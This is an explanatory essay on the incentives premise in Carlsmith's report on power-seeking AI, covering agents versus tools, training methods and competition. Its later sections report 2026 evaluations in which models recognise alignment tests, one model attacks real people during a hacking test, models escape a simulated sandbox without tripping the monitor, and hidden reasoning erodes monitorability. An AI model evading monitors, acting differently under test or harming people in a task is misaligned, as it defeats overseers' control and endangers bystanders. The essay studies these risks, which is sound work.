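# Joe Carlsmith's incentives premise in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

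## What the premise says and what counts as an incentive

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how this could happen by 2070 if people build AI systems whose objectives turn out to be wrong, and those systems gain power over humanity and keep it. He broke the argument into six premises so that readers could say where they disagreed. The second, the incentives premise, holds that once people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, and can afford to, there will be strong incentives to build it. Carlsmith gave this premise a subjective probability of 80%.

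Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He released it in April 2021 with a post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which described its views as rough, unstable and his own rather than the institution's. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, and in June 2022 he put the report on arXiv, a public server for research papers. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith 2023) announced an edition less than half as long, for an Oxford University Press volume on longtermism. He now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, and he explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

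The six premises all concern the period up to 2070. "APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In plain words, and with the short labels from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they run:

1. Possibility: people become able to build APS systems, at a price they can bear.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
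4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion in total).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise after the first conditional on all those before it. His 80% is therefore the probability of Incentives assuming that Possibility is true, and the chance that both hold is P(Possibility) × P(Incentives | Possibility). The other four premises enter the product in the same way. Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the premises as freestanding claims, which makes them easier to discuss but hides the fact that doubts about the pace of AI research count against Possibility and have no bearing on Incentives. Somebody who thinks APS systems are almost certainly out of reach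 before 2070 could still consistently put 95% on the incentives premise. The condition also supposes that people can afford APS systems, so absolute cost is no objection to Incentives. Relative cost still matters, because an affordable APS system might cost more than some other way of doing the same job.

### What makes something an APS system

The first condition, advanced capability, concerns only results. A system meets it by outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system need not match people at everything, and he deliberately sets the bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". He concedes that some systems that meet this condition would be too weak to threaten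 anyone, even in large numbers.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, with the help of models of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes rate well by some criteria. Carlsmith sets aside whether a machine "really" does this internally. He requires the machine to do something close enough to it that treating the machine as a planner predicts its behaviour well.

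Strategic awareness requires a world model broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this model to make its plans.

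Carlsmith's test cases show that a system can be an agentic planner without having strategic awareness. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. He classifies self-driving cars the same way, based on an understanding of them that he says he had not checked. They plan by combining long-range routes on a rather bare map with short-range predictions of traffic, but their model is far too narrow to represent power over people.

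GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, was harder to classify because its text alone could not show whether it did something like planning to produce it. Even with a rich enough model of the world, it would have qualified only if it planned with that model. Carlsmith does not count a system that writes an excellent business plan on request as engaging in agentic planning unless it produced the text to advance an objective. Thermostats and forest fires don't qualify either, because they bring about outcomes fairly reliably without planning anything.

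The definition is looser than the word "agent" might suggest. An APS system doesn't need an explicit utility function (an internal formula that scores outcomes), and it doesn't have to be usefully describable as maximising one. Its objectives can be short-term, complicated or changeable. It may plan only on some occasions, and it may have no objective until someone gives it a task. A system can qualify even if it only answers questions or never learns anything after its release. A modular system, whose specialised components together do a job that none does alone, also qualifies if the whole plans with strategic awareness, even if no component does.

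This loose definition makes the incentives premise more plausible. A firm that wants an assistant to take on a difficult project, finish it and stop may well be asking for an APS system, even though it has no interest in a machine with lifelong ambitions. The same looseness makes the later premises harder to support, because there is less reason to expect an assistant with short, bounded objectives to seek lasting power. Carlsmith's definition does not require a tireless schemer with one fixed goal, though readers who picture one will find the incentives premise far-fetched.

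### Flammable tables

Carlsmith assumes that there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities. For example, people would buy a machine that did better research than the best scientists. He then argues that these incentives extend to machines that also plan and have strategic awareness.

Carlsmith uses "incentive" in an unusually wide sense. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material available. Then, in his usage, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones.

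Carlsmith gives no figures for the example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose each buyer would pay $20 extra for a table that does not burn, and fire-resistant wood adds $50 to the cost of making one. The workshop makes flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer fire-resistant ones. If the resistant wood added only $10, the same preference would give the workshop an incentive to use it. A preference for safety can therefore outweigh the incentive to leave safety out, if customers would pay more for it than the workshop saves by omitting it.

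In the case of AI, agentic planning and strategic awareness play the role that flammability plays in the example. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect pressure towards them: they are useful, the available training methods may make building APS systems the most efficient way to get a useful product, and they may arise as side effects of making systems more sophisticated. Only the first reason requires anyone to want these properties. In a talk to a Harvard student group in March 2022, Carlsmith added that agency might emerge even when developers try to prevent it, though he called this more speculative.

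The incentives premise can be true even if no company, government or customer wants an agent. This strains the ordinary meaning of "incentive", which is something a person responds to. A workshop that doesn't know wood burns has an incentive to make tables, but not, in the ordinary sense, to make flammable ones. Carlsmith allows for developers in a similar position, who don't expect planning to appear in their system and can't tell whether it has. For his purposes, it is enough that the pressure to make the product results in systems that plan.

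The wide sense also makes the premise harder to refute. Strong demand for agents supports it, but weak demand does not refute it, because developers could still build agents if the methods were cheap, or produce them as a side effect. This worry is less serious because Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, where "incentive" has its everyday meaning, rather than on side effects.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

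Possibility, the premise that APS systems are feasible, is separate from the incentives premise. A technology can be feasible without there being much incentive to build it. For example, engineers have known how to build supersonic airliners since the 1960s, but airlines have mostly not bought them.

The premise is also stronger than the claim that somebody will try to build an agent, which a single curious laboratory would make true. It concerns APS systems, and much of what people call an agent has neither advanced capability nor strategic awareness. Carlsmith mentions scientific curiosity as a reason someone might build a dangerous APS system without any strong incentive, so some of the risk remains even if the premise is false. In a reply to a reader under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he named Incentives and Alignment Difficulty as the premises most likely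 to be false in a world where the catastrophe happens anyway. He did not think such cases made up more than about half of the total risk.

The premise also does not say that anyone will deploy misaligned systems, meaning systems that behave in unintended ways because of a problem with their objectives. In a world full of well-behaved APS systems, Incentives would be true and Power-Seeking false. Incentives and misalignment are still linked, however. When Carlsmith restates the argument without the incentives premise in the report's appendix, he lowers his credence in Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35%. He reasons that a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy when nobody has much to gain from APS systems.

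A subtler mistake is to read the premise as a forecast that people will build these systems. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* comes close to this when it groups Possibility and Incentives together as the claim that transformative AI will be agentic and strategically aware. Strong incentives make it likely that people will build such systems, but a law or treaty might still prevent it. None of the six premises states outright that APS systems will exist, though the words "some deployed APS systems" at the start of Power-Seeking presuppose it.

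### "Build", "deploy" and "strong"

Carlsmith's wording of the premise changes within the report. In the introduction, he writes of strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in section 8, where he assigns the probabilities, he writes only "build". In the shorter 2023 edition, he includes deployment again, writing "create and deploy".

The introduction's wording is the stronger claim because it requires incentives to deploy APS systems as well as build them. A laboratory might have strong reasons to build an APS system for research, or to learn what a rival could do with one, and good reason not to deploy it. An incentive to build would be enough to satisfy the wording in section 8. The 80% applies to that weaker wording, which matters when comparing it with an estimate based on the introduction. In practice the gap is probably small, because Carlsmith defends the figure by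 pointing to tasks that people want AI systems to perform, and a system that is never deployed performs few of them.

"Strong" is harder to interpret. For Power-Seeking, Carlsmith offers a dollar figure as a guide to "high-impact". He gives no such guide for the strength of an incentive, whether in money, the number of organisations that have it, or the share of AI work that would go to APS systems. At the start of section 3 he asks about incentives "especially on a widespread scale", so he may mean more than one profitable niche, but the premise itself does not include that phrase. It is also unclear whether he means the incentive to build APS systems before or after subtracting the reasons against it, such as fear of accidents or regulation. He seems to mean after, since he lists the danger of APS systems among the considerations that might turn developers towards other designs.

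Carlsmith acknowledged that he had not made the premises precise enough for a prediction market. In 2025, readers were still arguing over the word "strong". Two people who expect the same future could give the premise quite different probabilities because they disagree about how large an incentive must be to count as strong.

### If the premise is false

Carlsmith gave the premise a 20% chance of being false, and his account of that case is the clearest guide to what the premise means. In that case, non-APS systems are, in his phrase, "basically the only game in town". Machines may still outperform the best humans at research or strategy, since the incentives to automate such work remain. But they may be collections of specialised or modular systems that do not amount to an APS system even in combination, or neural networks that do the work without planning and strategic awareness in his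 sense.

On this account, the success of a translation program or a protein classifier does not count against the premise, because Carlsmith expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy whether or not the premise is true. A company running its business on many small components does not count against it either, unless the components together fail to plan with strategic awareness. Evidence against the premise would have to show non-APS systems taking over work that seems to call for an agent, such as running a long scientific project or a military campaign, and doing it so well and so cheaply that hardly anybody uses APS systems for it. A future in which APS systems did a modest share of such work would be harder to judge, because Carlsmith's "basically" allows a few exceptions and he does not say how many would make the premise true.

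## Whether agentic AI is more useful than the alternatives

Carlsmith's main argument for the incentives premise is that APS systems would be useful, because people want machines to do things that seem to require planning and strategic awareness, or that go much better with them. He writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems had no special advantage over other systems at the tasks people care about. So the argument works only if APS systems are more useful than whatever else the same money would buy.

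### Acting without a rehearsal

Carlsmith argues that agentic planning is especially powerful in complicated, new environments that leave little room for trial and error. A Go program can play millions of games and keep the strategies that win, but a company can't launch the same product a million times. In such environments, it helps a system to predict what each available action would bring about and choose the one whose outcome scores best. Selling a profitable product and running a research programme are both tasks of this kind, and so are many of the smaller jobs within them, such as deciding which information to gather or how to divide a budget.

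Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the report, accepted the conclusion but doubted this argument for it. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that systems that plan aren't inherently more useful than systems that only learn, because enough experience could teach a learner any useful behaviour. For example, a version of AlphaGo that didn't plan could in principle match the standard version by playing enough games. Carlsmith replied with a deliberately extreme case in which a system arrives on a new planet and must work out, by a deadline, how to build a car from unfamiliar materials. He found it hard to see how a system could do that without predicting the results of its actions.

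The two partly meant different things by planning. Garfinkel meant using simulated experience to improve a system's policy, its overall mapping from inputs to actions. Carlsmith meant something a system does when it decides what to do next, whether or not its policy changes. In practice their views were close, since Garfinkel also thought that developers who ruled out planning would often reach the same performance dramatically less efficiently. Little more than that is enough to support the incentives premise, because buyers care what a system costs and real-world experience is expensive.

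The case for strategic awareness covers fewer tasks. Carlsmith links strategic awareness to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other agents (including people) and recognise routes to a goal. He also says that anyone who wants help with business, military or political strategy will want a system that can recognise and use the available levers of power. For example, a system planning a hostile takeover of a company has to represent who controls the votes and what the buyer could do after winning them, while a system that schedules lorries needs far less strategic awareness.

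### Advice, prediction and the person who approves them

A cautious buyer might want an AI system that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this kind of system "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Carlsmith doubts that limiting AI to advice removes the demand for planning. A sophisticated forecasting system might do better if it planned which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to pursue, even if it only answered questions.

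The writer Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that tools will lose to agents on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument is that as AI systems get faster, waiting for a person slows the job proportionally more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check and approve the result. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better system does its part in six minutes and the check still takes an hour, removing the person makes the job eleven times faster.

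Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess is a favourable case for the argument because everyone agrees on who won. When an architect shows a client three designs, the client's choice partly determines which one is right, so it isn't a delay in finding the right answer.

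Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns and infers better if it can choose what to look at, which data to gather and how long to compute. For example, a medical trial that can stop once the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it operates for long enough to make up for any losses from exploring.

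A larger difficulty is that Gwern's "agency" is much broader than Carlsmith's. A neural network that concentrates its computation on one corner of a photograph makes a choice in Gwern's sense, but it need not plan with a model of the world, let alone understand power. The argument gives good reason to expect adaptive systems, but it supports agentic planning only where a system has to predict the results of its choices.

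### Why an automated economy might do without agents

Carlsmith presents the opposing case himself, drawing heavily on an unpublished list by Garfinkel. Translating, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level machines had reached by 2021. Most of the work that brings power may turn out to be similar once engineers understand it well enough. Specialisation has benefits, as it does in a factory, and a machine that does one narrow job has less need for a broad understanding of the world. Most AI systems in 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which may be a clue to where the economic incentives lie. Builders may also avoid these properties because they are dangerous, or because a system that has them might deserve moral concern.

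Together these points make it plausible that companies will automate research and strategy piece by piece and never find a task that only an agent could do. The point about the AI of 2021 is the weakest because, as Carlsmith notes, engineers at the time could not build much else, so the products on sale are weak evidence of what customers would have bought. Danger and moral concern would restrain only the builders who take them seriously, and he expects that some won't.

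Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that AI could do difficult things without planning, which accounts for most of the 20% probability he gives to the premise being false. People plan in order to do difficult things, so they assume that machines will have to plan too, just as they might assume that a squirrel burying nuts is planning for the winter. Carlsmith's impression is that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI will need Y" have a "quite poor" record. For example, someone might have expected that writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft would require high-level planning, or that driving would require a rich understanding of what is going on.

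These examples don't all count equally against the intuition. Carlsmith says only that it was unclear whether GPT-3-like systems and the StarCraft program AlphaStar planned, so neither is a confirmed case of a machine succeeding without planning. Self-driving cars are a clearer example, but they do plan their routes; they turned out not to need broad understanding. His examples are therefore stronger evidence against predictions that tasks would require strategic awareness than against predictions that they would require planning.

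### A chief executive in four parts

Suppose that a company wants to automate the long-term planning its chief executive does. Carlsmith imagines the company doing this with four systems, none of which is an APS system:

1. A forecaster predicts what a given plan would do to the company's long-term earnings.
2. A generator proposes plans that the forecaster will rate highly.
3. A third system predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
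4. A fourth breaks an approved plan into smaller tasks and assigns them to further systems.

If the generator proposes a factory abroad, the forecaster might predict high earnings, while the third system might predict that the judges would object to the labour conditions. The generator then proposes another plan. Once a plan passes both tests, the fourth system sends out instructions to find a site, hire builders and so on. The company then has a machine that tries to raise earnings by legal and ethical means, even though no single component is trying to do that.

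Carlsmith concludes that the combination exhibits both agentic planning and strategic awareness. It plans because it selects actions by their predicted effects and then carries them out, as its designers intended. Whether it has strategic awareness depends on the forecaster. A forecaster that extrapolates from past sales would not supply it, but one that predicts how rivals and regulators would react if the company came to dominate its market might. To count as an APS system, the combination would also need advanced capability, which it would probably have with a forecaster that good.

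Garfinkel thought that modular structure might matter more than the report allowed. In the Open Philanthropy questionnaire, he pointed out that engineering on the scale of the International Space Station takes a network of thousands of people and many pieces of software, and he would bet on automated engineering staying modular to a significant degree. If it does, studying large institutions might be a better guide to the risks than studying single neural networks, and keeping people at certain points in the process would be a more promising safeguard.

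Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He said that Google, for example, is an agent in a sense, but that nobody should predict its behaviour by treating it as a very big human. But he rejected the inference that modularity makes the problem disappear. If developers can't write the basic skills by hand and have to train networks to supply them, much of the important thinking will happen inside the modules, where it may be hard to inspect. Even if Garfinkel is right that the future will be modular, the incentives premise can still be true, because a modular system can count as an APS system.

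### Services instead of agents

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for the modular alternative. Drexler starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. He argues that no single service requires every skill, and that a general ability to develop new services would cover whatever is missing. He therefore finds the practical incentives to build a self-directed, self-improving general agent surprisingly weak. In his view, scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition favour building one, but military and economic competition don't in themselves.

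He illustrates this with a system for engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns the conversation into a concept, and another turns the concept into a technical specification. The core of the system proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that survive screening and comparison may go on to production. No component has the job of improving itself or steering the world towards a preferred state. Human oversight adds value here, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

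This is a good answer to Gwern's argument about delay where the client's judgement matters. Drexler accepts the argument where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but not for strategy. Leaders have time to think about long-term plans, and a machine that can make excellent decisions can offer them excellent options. American nuclear planners, for example, have revised their strategy over decades, even though it provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. For reasons like these, Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. He also argues that people can set goals for automated AI research and monitor it from outside without slowing it down, but he limits this claim to basic research and says that real-world applications raise different concerns.

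Carlsmith accepts that human components can be a useful check, but he expects pressure to reduce their role. As the machines around them get faster and more sophisticated, people become "a greater and greater drag" on what the whole system can do. He adds that a person who doesn't meaningfully constrain the result may as well be a machine. For example, an executive who approves the top-ranked plan because there is no time to study the others hasn't kept much control.

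Drexler and Carlsmith disagree partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. Drexler argues mainly against agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and his own proposal includes "stable, task-focused agents". Under Carlsmith's looser definition, a task-focused agent is an APS system if it is skilled enough and understands the world well enough. The incentives premise would therefore still be true even if nearly all of Drexler's predictions were right.

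Drexler returned to the subject four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than structures made of task-focused ones. But he had expected each specialised service to come from a specialised system, and instead single language models were translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. Although he thought other AI services had reduced the value of such agents, he had come to expect much the same outcome as proponents of the usefulness argument, that developers would probably build them.

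### Self-propelled vehicles

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought that 80% was too low. He compared agents to automobiles, meaning literally machines that move themselves. When steam engines were new, a sceptic could have noted that existing engines did not move themselves and taken this as a clue to which engines would matter economically. Vehicles spread because one general design, plus some roads, handles almost any load, even though a purpose-built conveyor would have been better for most particular jobs. Kokotajlo expected agents to have the same advantage, because a developer pays once for a general planner and then copies it for many jobs, including jobs that a specialised tool would do better.

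He also defended the intuition that Carlsmith distrusts, noting that self-driving cars did turn out to need path-finding and that board-game programs did benefit from searching ahead. He added that some of the tasks people will want to automate are agency tasks by definition, such as "learn how the world works, make a plan to achieve X and carry it out". Anything that does this is an agent, but few customers ask for the task in those words. They ask for X, and Drexler disputes that the cheapest way to get X is to use a single machine that learns, plans and acts.

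In the discussion that followed, one reader accused Kokotajlo of underestimating hindsight bias, since cars and computers look inevitable to people who grew up with them. To recover the uncertainty of 1950, someone would have to study the alternatives open at the time, and might not get much above 90% confidence even for computers. The reader also pointed out that Carlsmith's figure implies that doubts like his turn out wrong about four times in five, so a case in which they were wrong is no evidence against him. Even calling a technology "useful" can mean very little, since quantum computers have uses but may remain a niche product.

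Kokotajlo said he had meant only to show that confidence above 90% is sometimes reasonable despite doubts of this kind, and that readers who didn't share his intuition about early engines and computers should give that part of his argument no weight. He conceded that he still needed to make a positive case for a higher number. The analogy, then, shows how general-purpose machines can win out over superior specialised ones, but not how likely AI is to follow that pattern.

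### Agents on the market by late 2026

Personal agents on sale in late 2026 browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that their users connect, so customers can now choose between AI that advises and AI that acts. Gwern had argued that people using a map program really want to be at their destination, not good directions. These agents come closer to that because they book the trip as well as suggesting the route. However, letting an agent buy a train ticket is different from handing over important work.

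Performance on long tasks is stronger evidence that planning is useful. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent can't complete a job that long with one good guess. It has to divide the work, test the parts and change its approach when something fails. Developers also run agents in large teams. This partly fits Drexler's picture, since many components share the work and people can direct it. But the components are themselves agents, which suggests that dividing up a large job can increase the need for systems that plan.

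All this strongly supports the agentic-planning part of the definition, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that customers want strategic awareness. A shopping agent needs to understand shops and a coding agent needs to understand software, but neither has to represent what would follow from gaining power over people.

The demand for strategic awareness should be strongest in corporate, political and military strategy, where Drexler expects leaders to keep the decisions for themselves. Even if they do, they may still want a system with strategic awareness to advise them, because an adviser who can't predict what a rival would do with more power isn't much use to a general or a chief executive. Whether that system would also be an agentic planner depends on how much planning good advice requires.

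## How training methods, side effects and competition could lead to agents

Carlsmith's other two grounds for the incentives premise concern systems that plan, or understand power, because of how developers make them. Customers may get strategic awareness even if they have no use for it. Both grounds count as "incentives" only in the broad sense of his flammable-table example.

### One general model for many jobs

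The second ground concerns training data, which Carlsmith thinks may be scarce for most useful tasks. A developer can train a translation program on millions of translated sentences, but nobody has millions of examples of a well-run merger. If data is scarce, the best approach may be to build one system that can learn new tasks from very few examples. He imagines developers training agents with a broad picture of how the world works, perhaps by having them interact in simulated environments or through something like natural selection, and then adapting them to particular jobs, some of which might not need an agent.

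Developers of leading models have trained them in a different order. They first pretrain a network on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Then they apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, on tasks such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simpler version of this process. The researchers rewarded a pretrained model mainly for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model learned to write longer solutions, check its steps and go back when an approach failed.

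This history supports Carlsmith's guess that developers would make one general system and adapt it, but it gives less support to the idea that they would need agents to get generality. GPT-3 could already pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it was unclear whether it planned at all. Much of the generality came from predicting text. Developers added much of the agency later because they wanted systems that could finish long tasks, so that agency falls under the usefulness argument.

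Training methods still create some pressure of their own towards agentic systems. Kokotajlo argued that a company that has paid for one general planner can copy it for many jobs. A customer who wants a letter translated may then use a system that is capable of agentic planning but does none for that job, and the system still meets Carlsmith's definition. The pressure would weaken if small, specialised models became so much cheaper to run that the savings covered the cost of developing them.

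Carlsmith also discusses strategic awareness. He says that training a system on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to keep it ignorant of its situation. That text includes material on computing, companies, wars and switching off AI. Developers could filter out some of it, but a system that helps run a data centre or advises a chief executive needs much of the same knowledge.

Some developers aren't trying to keep their models ignorant anyway. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by the forum writer cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, encourages the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model can hardly follow that guidance without some idea of what a test is and who might be running it.

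### Planning and knowledge as side effects

Carlsmith's third ground is that planning and strategic awareness might appear without anyone aiming for them, or prove hard to prevent. He describes three ways this could happen. In one, a developer trains a system to do something that doesn't look like agency, such as predicting text, and the training produces internal computation that makes and carries out plans. Carlsmith expects this to be more likely the more useful planning is, because training that strongly favors whatever works will tend to find it. He cites a precedent from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Natural selection doesn't plan, but it selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who do. It also produced many species that plan little or not at all, so the precedent shows only that this can happen.

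A system's behaviour alone can't confirm this route, since a long list of habits can look like a plan. Researchers would have to find a representation of a future outcome that forms inside the system before it acts, and show that changing the representation changes the action. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, it represented candidate words to end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

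Haiku plans when it chooses its rhymes in advance, but this planning spans only a dozen words and doesn't require a model of power. Text prediction alone may not have produced it, since Haiku had also been through further training. Still, nobody had set out to teach the model to do this.

Carlsmith added that designers might not be able to tell whether planning had developed. Recent tests make this worry more serious. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a post on its tests of leading models before release. One test measured how hard a mathematical problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best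 of the models tested earlier had managed only six-minute problems. Although solving equations silently isn't the same as pursuing an objective, a system that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also do a good deal of unwritten planning, and a developer who read only its written reasoning would miss it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

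The second route is inference, in which a system learns one thing from its data and works out another, strategically important thing that people didn't foresee. Treutlein and colleagues tested for inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by withholding a fact and seeing whether a language model could recover it. They trained the model on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, and it could then say that the unnamed city was Paris. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models, and the fact it recovered was not strategically important. The researchers also knew what there was to infer, whereas Carlsmith worries about inferences that nobody expects. But the experiment shows why filtering training data may not keep a system from learning a fact, since evidence for the fact can remain even if developers delete every sentence that states it.

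In Carlsmith's third route, modules interact in complicated ways and produce agency that nobody designed. His automated chief executive was different, because its designers meant its four parts to plan together. If a retailer used separate systems to set prices, order stock and place advertisements, they might together drive a local rival out of business. Ordinary markets produce such results without anyone planning them, so the result alone wouldn't show that the combined system was an agent. To confirm the third route, researchers would need to show that no module planned by itself, that the combination selected actions by their predicted effects, and that its designers hadn't intended this. Today's teams of AI agents are poor test cases because their members can already plan. This route has the least evidence of Carlsmith's three.

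### Recognising a test

AISI's tests also provide evidence about what models know of their own situation. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

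The 96% counts every run in which the model considered the possibility, even if it didn't believe it or act on it. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits. Investigators looked at readouts from inside the model, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of a test shaped its behavior. cheema reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the level where awareness was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The 96% and 43% come from different tests, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

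Recognising a test takes some of the same knowledge as strategic awareness. In 2021 Carlsmith noted that a system would need to be strategically sophisticated to behave well in testing while planning to seek power after deployment. It would need a model of itself, of people and of the difference between testing and deployment. A system that recognises tests has part of this knowledge, but it could recognise a test from its format without knowing how the results are used. Strategic awareness also requires the system to understand power and use that understanding in its plans.

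In July 2026, during a hacking test at AISI, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a model can wrongly conclude that it is in a test, and it can also state a fact about its situation that doesn't guide its actions. A system with either failing doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition, at least on that occasion.

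Another AISI experiment is closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. Researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which were 64% of its total, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

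A system can evade a monitor more easily if it can predict what the monitor will notice and plan around it. The researchers set the goal, but that matters less because an APS system need not have goals of its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence of strategic awareness than the 96% figure, though a simulated sandbox tests only a small part of what a system could know about power.

### Rivals and enhanced chimpanzees

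Carlsmith discusses competition in section 5.3, where he asks why people might deploy a system that is in fact liable to seek power. He doesn't include it among his three grounds for expecting agents, although it often comes up as one.

Carlsmith begins with relative advantage. If being first brings lasting profits or military superiority, a developer that spends time on safety risks losing those benefits to a competitor, in addition to paying its safety team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each plan to test a new system for six months, and the second finishes building three months after the first. The second can still release first if it tests for only two months. Expecting this, the first company cuts its own testing to four months, and now the second can win only by testing for less than one. Although each company responded sensibly to the other, between them they have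 removed most of the testing. In Carlsmith's account, this pressure continues until the competitors either accept more risk or drop out.

Carlsmith adds that a developer bears only part of the harm its system might do, much as a polluter bears little of the damage from its emissions. As more organisations become able to build APS systems, the chance grows that some of them will be overconfident or reckless. Those that spend least on safety may also be able to improve their systems' capabilities fastest.

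Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate the pressure to deploy AI systems. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning political strategies. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic starts, the pressure to use them is enormous. Candidates who refuse their help lose elections to those who accept it. As people rely on the chimpanzees more, the chimpanzees get more chances to take power.

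In this story, the chimpanzees already exist, so someone has already decided to breed them, and the incentives premise is about that decision. Part of the argument still applies, because a laboratory that foresees the demand has a reason to breed them, and a rival that has seen the first laboratory sell a vaccine has a stronger reason. Races may even be more likely in building AI systems than in deploying them, since a company can see what its competitors release but has to guess what they are training.

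The story also assumes that nothing else can design the vaccine. If specialised software could do it just as quickly, competition would push laboratories towards the software. Competition strengthens the incentive to build whatever works best, but the claim that agents work best has to come from the usefulness argument. Competition does independently weaken one reason for doubting the premise, which is that developers may avoid agency because it is dangerous. It does so because a company that expects its rivals to build agents gives up more by holding back.

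### Cases of restraint

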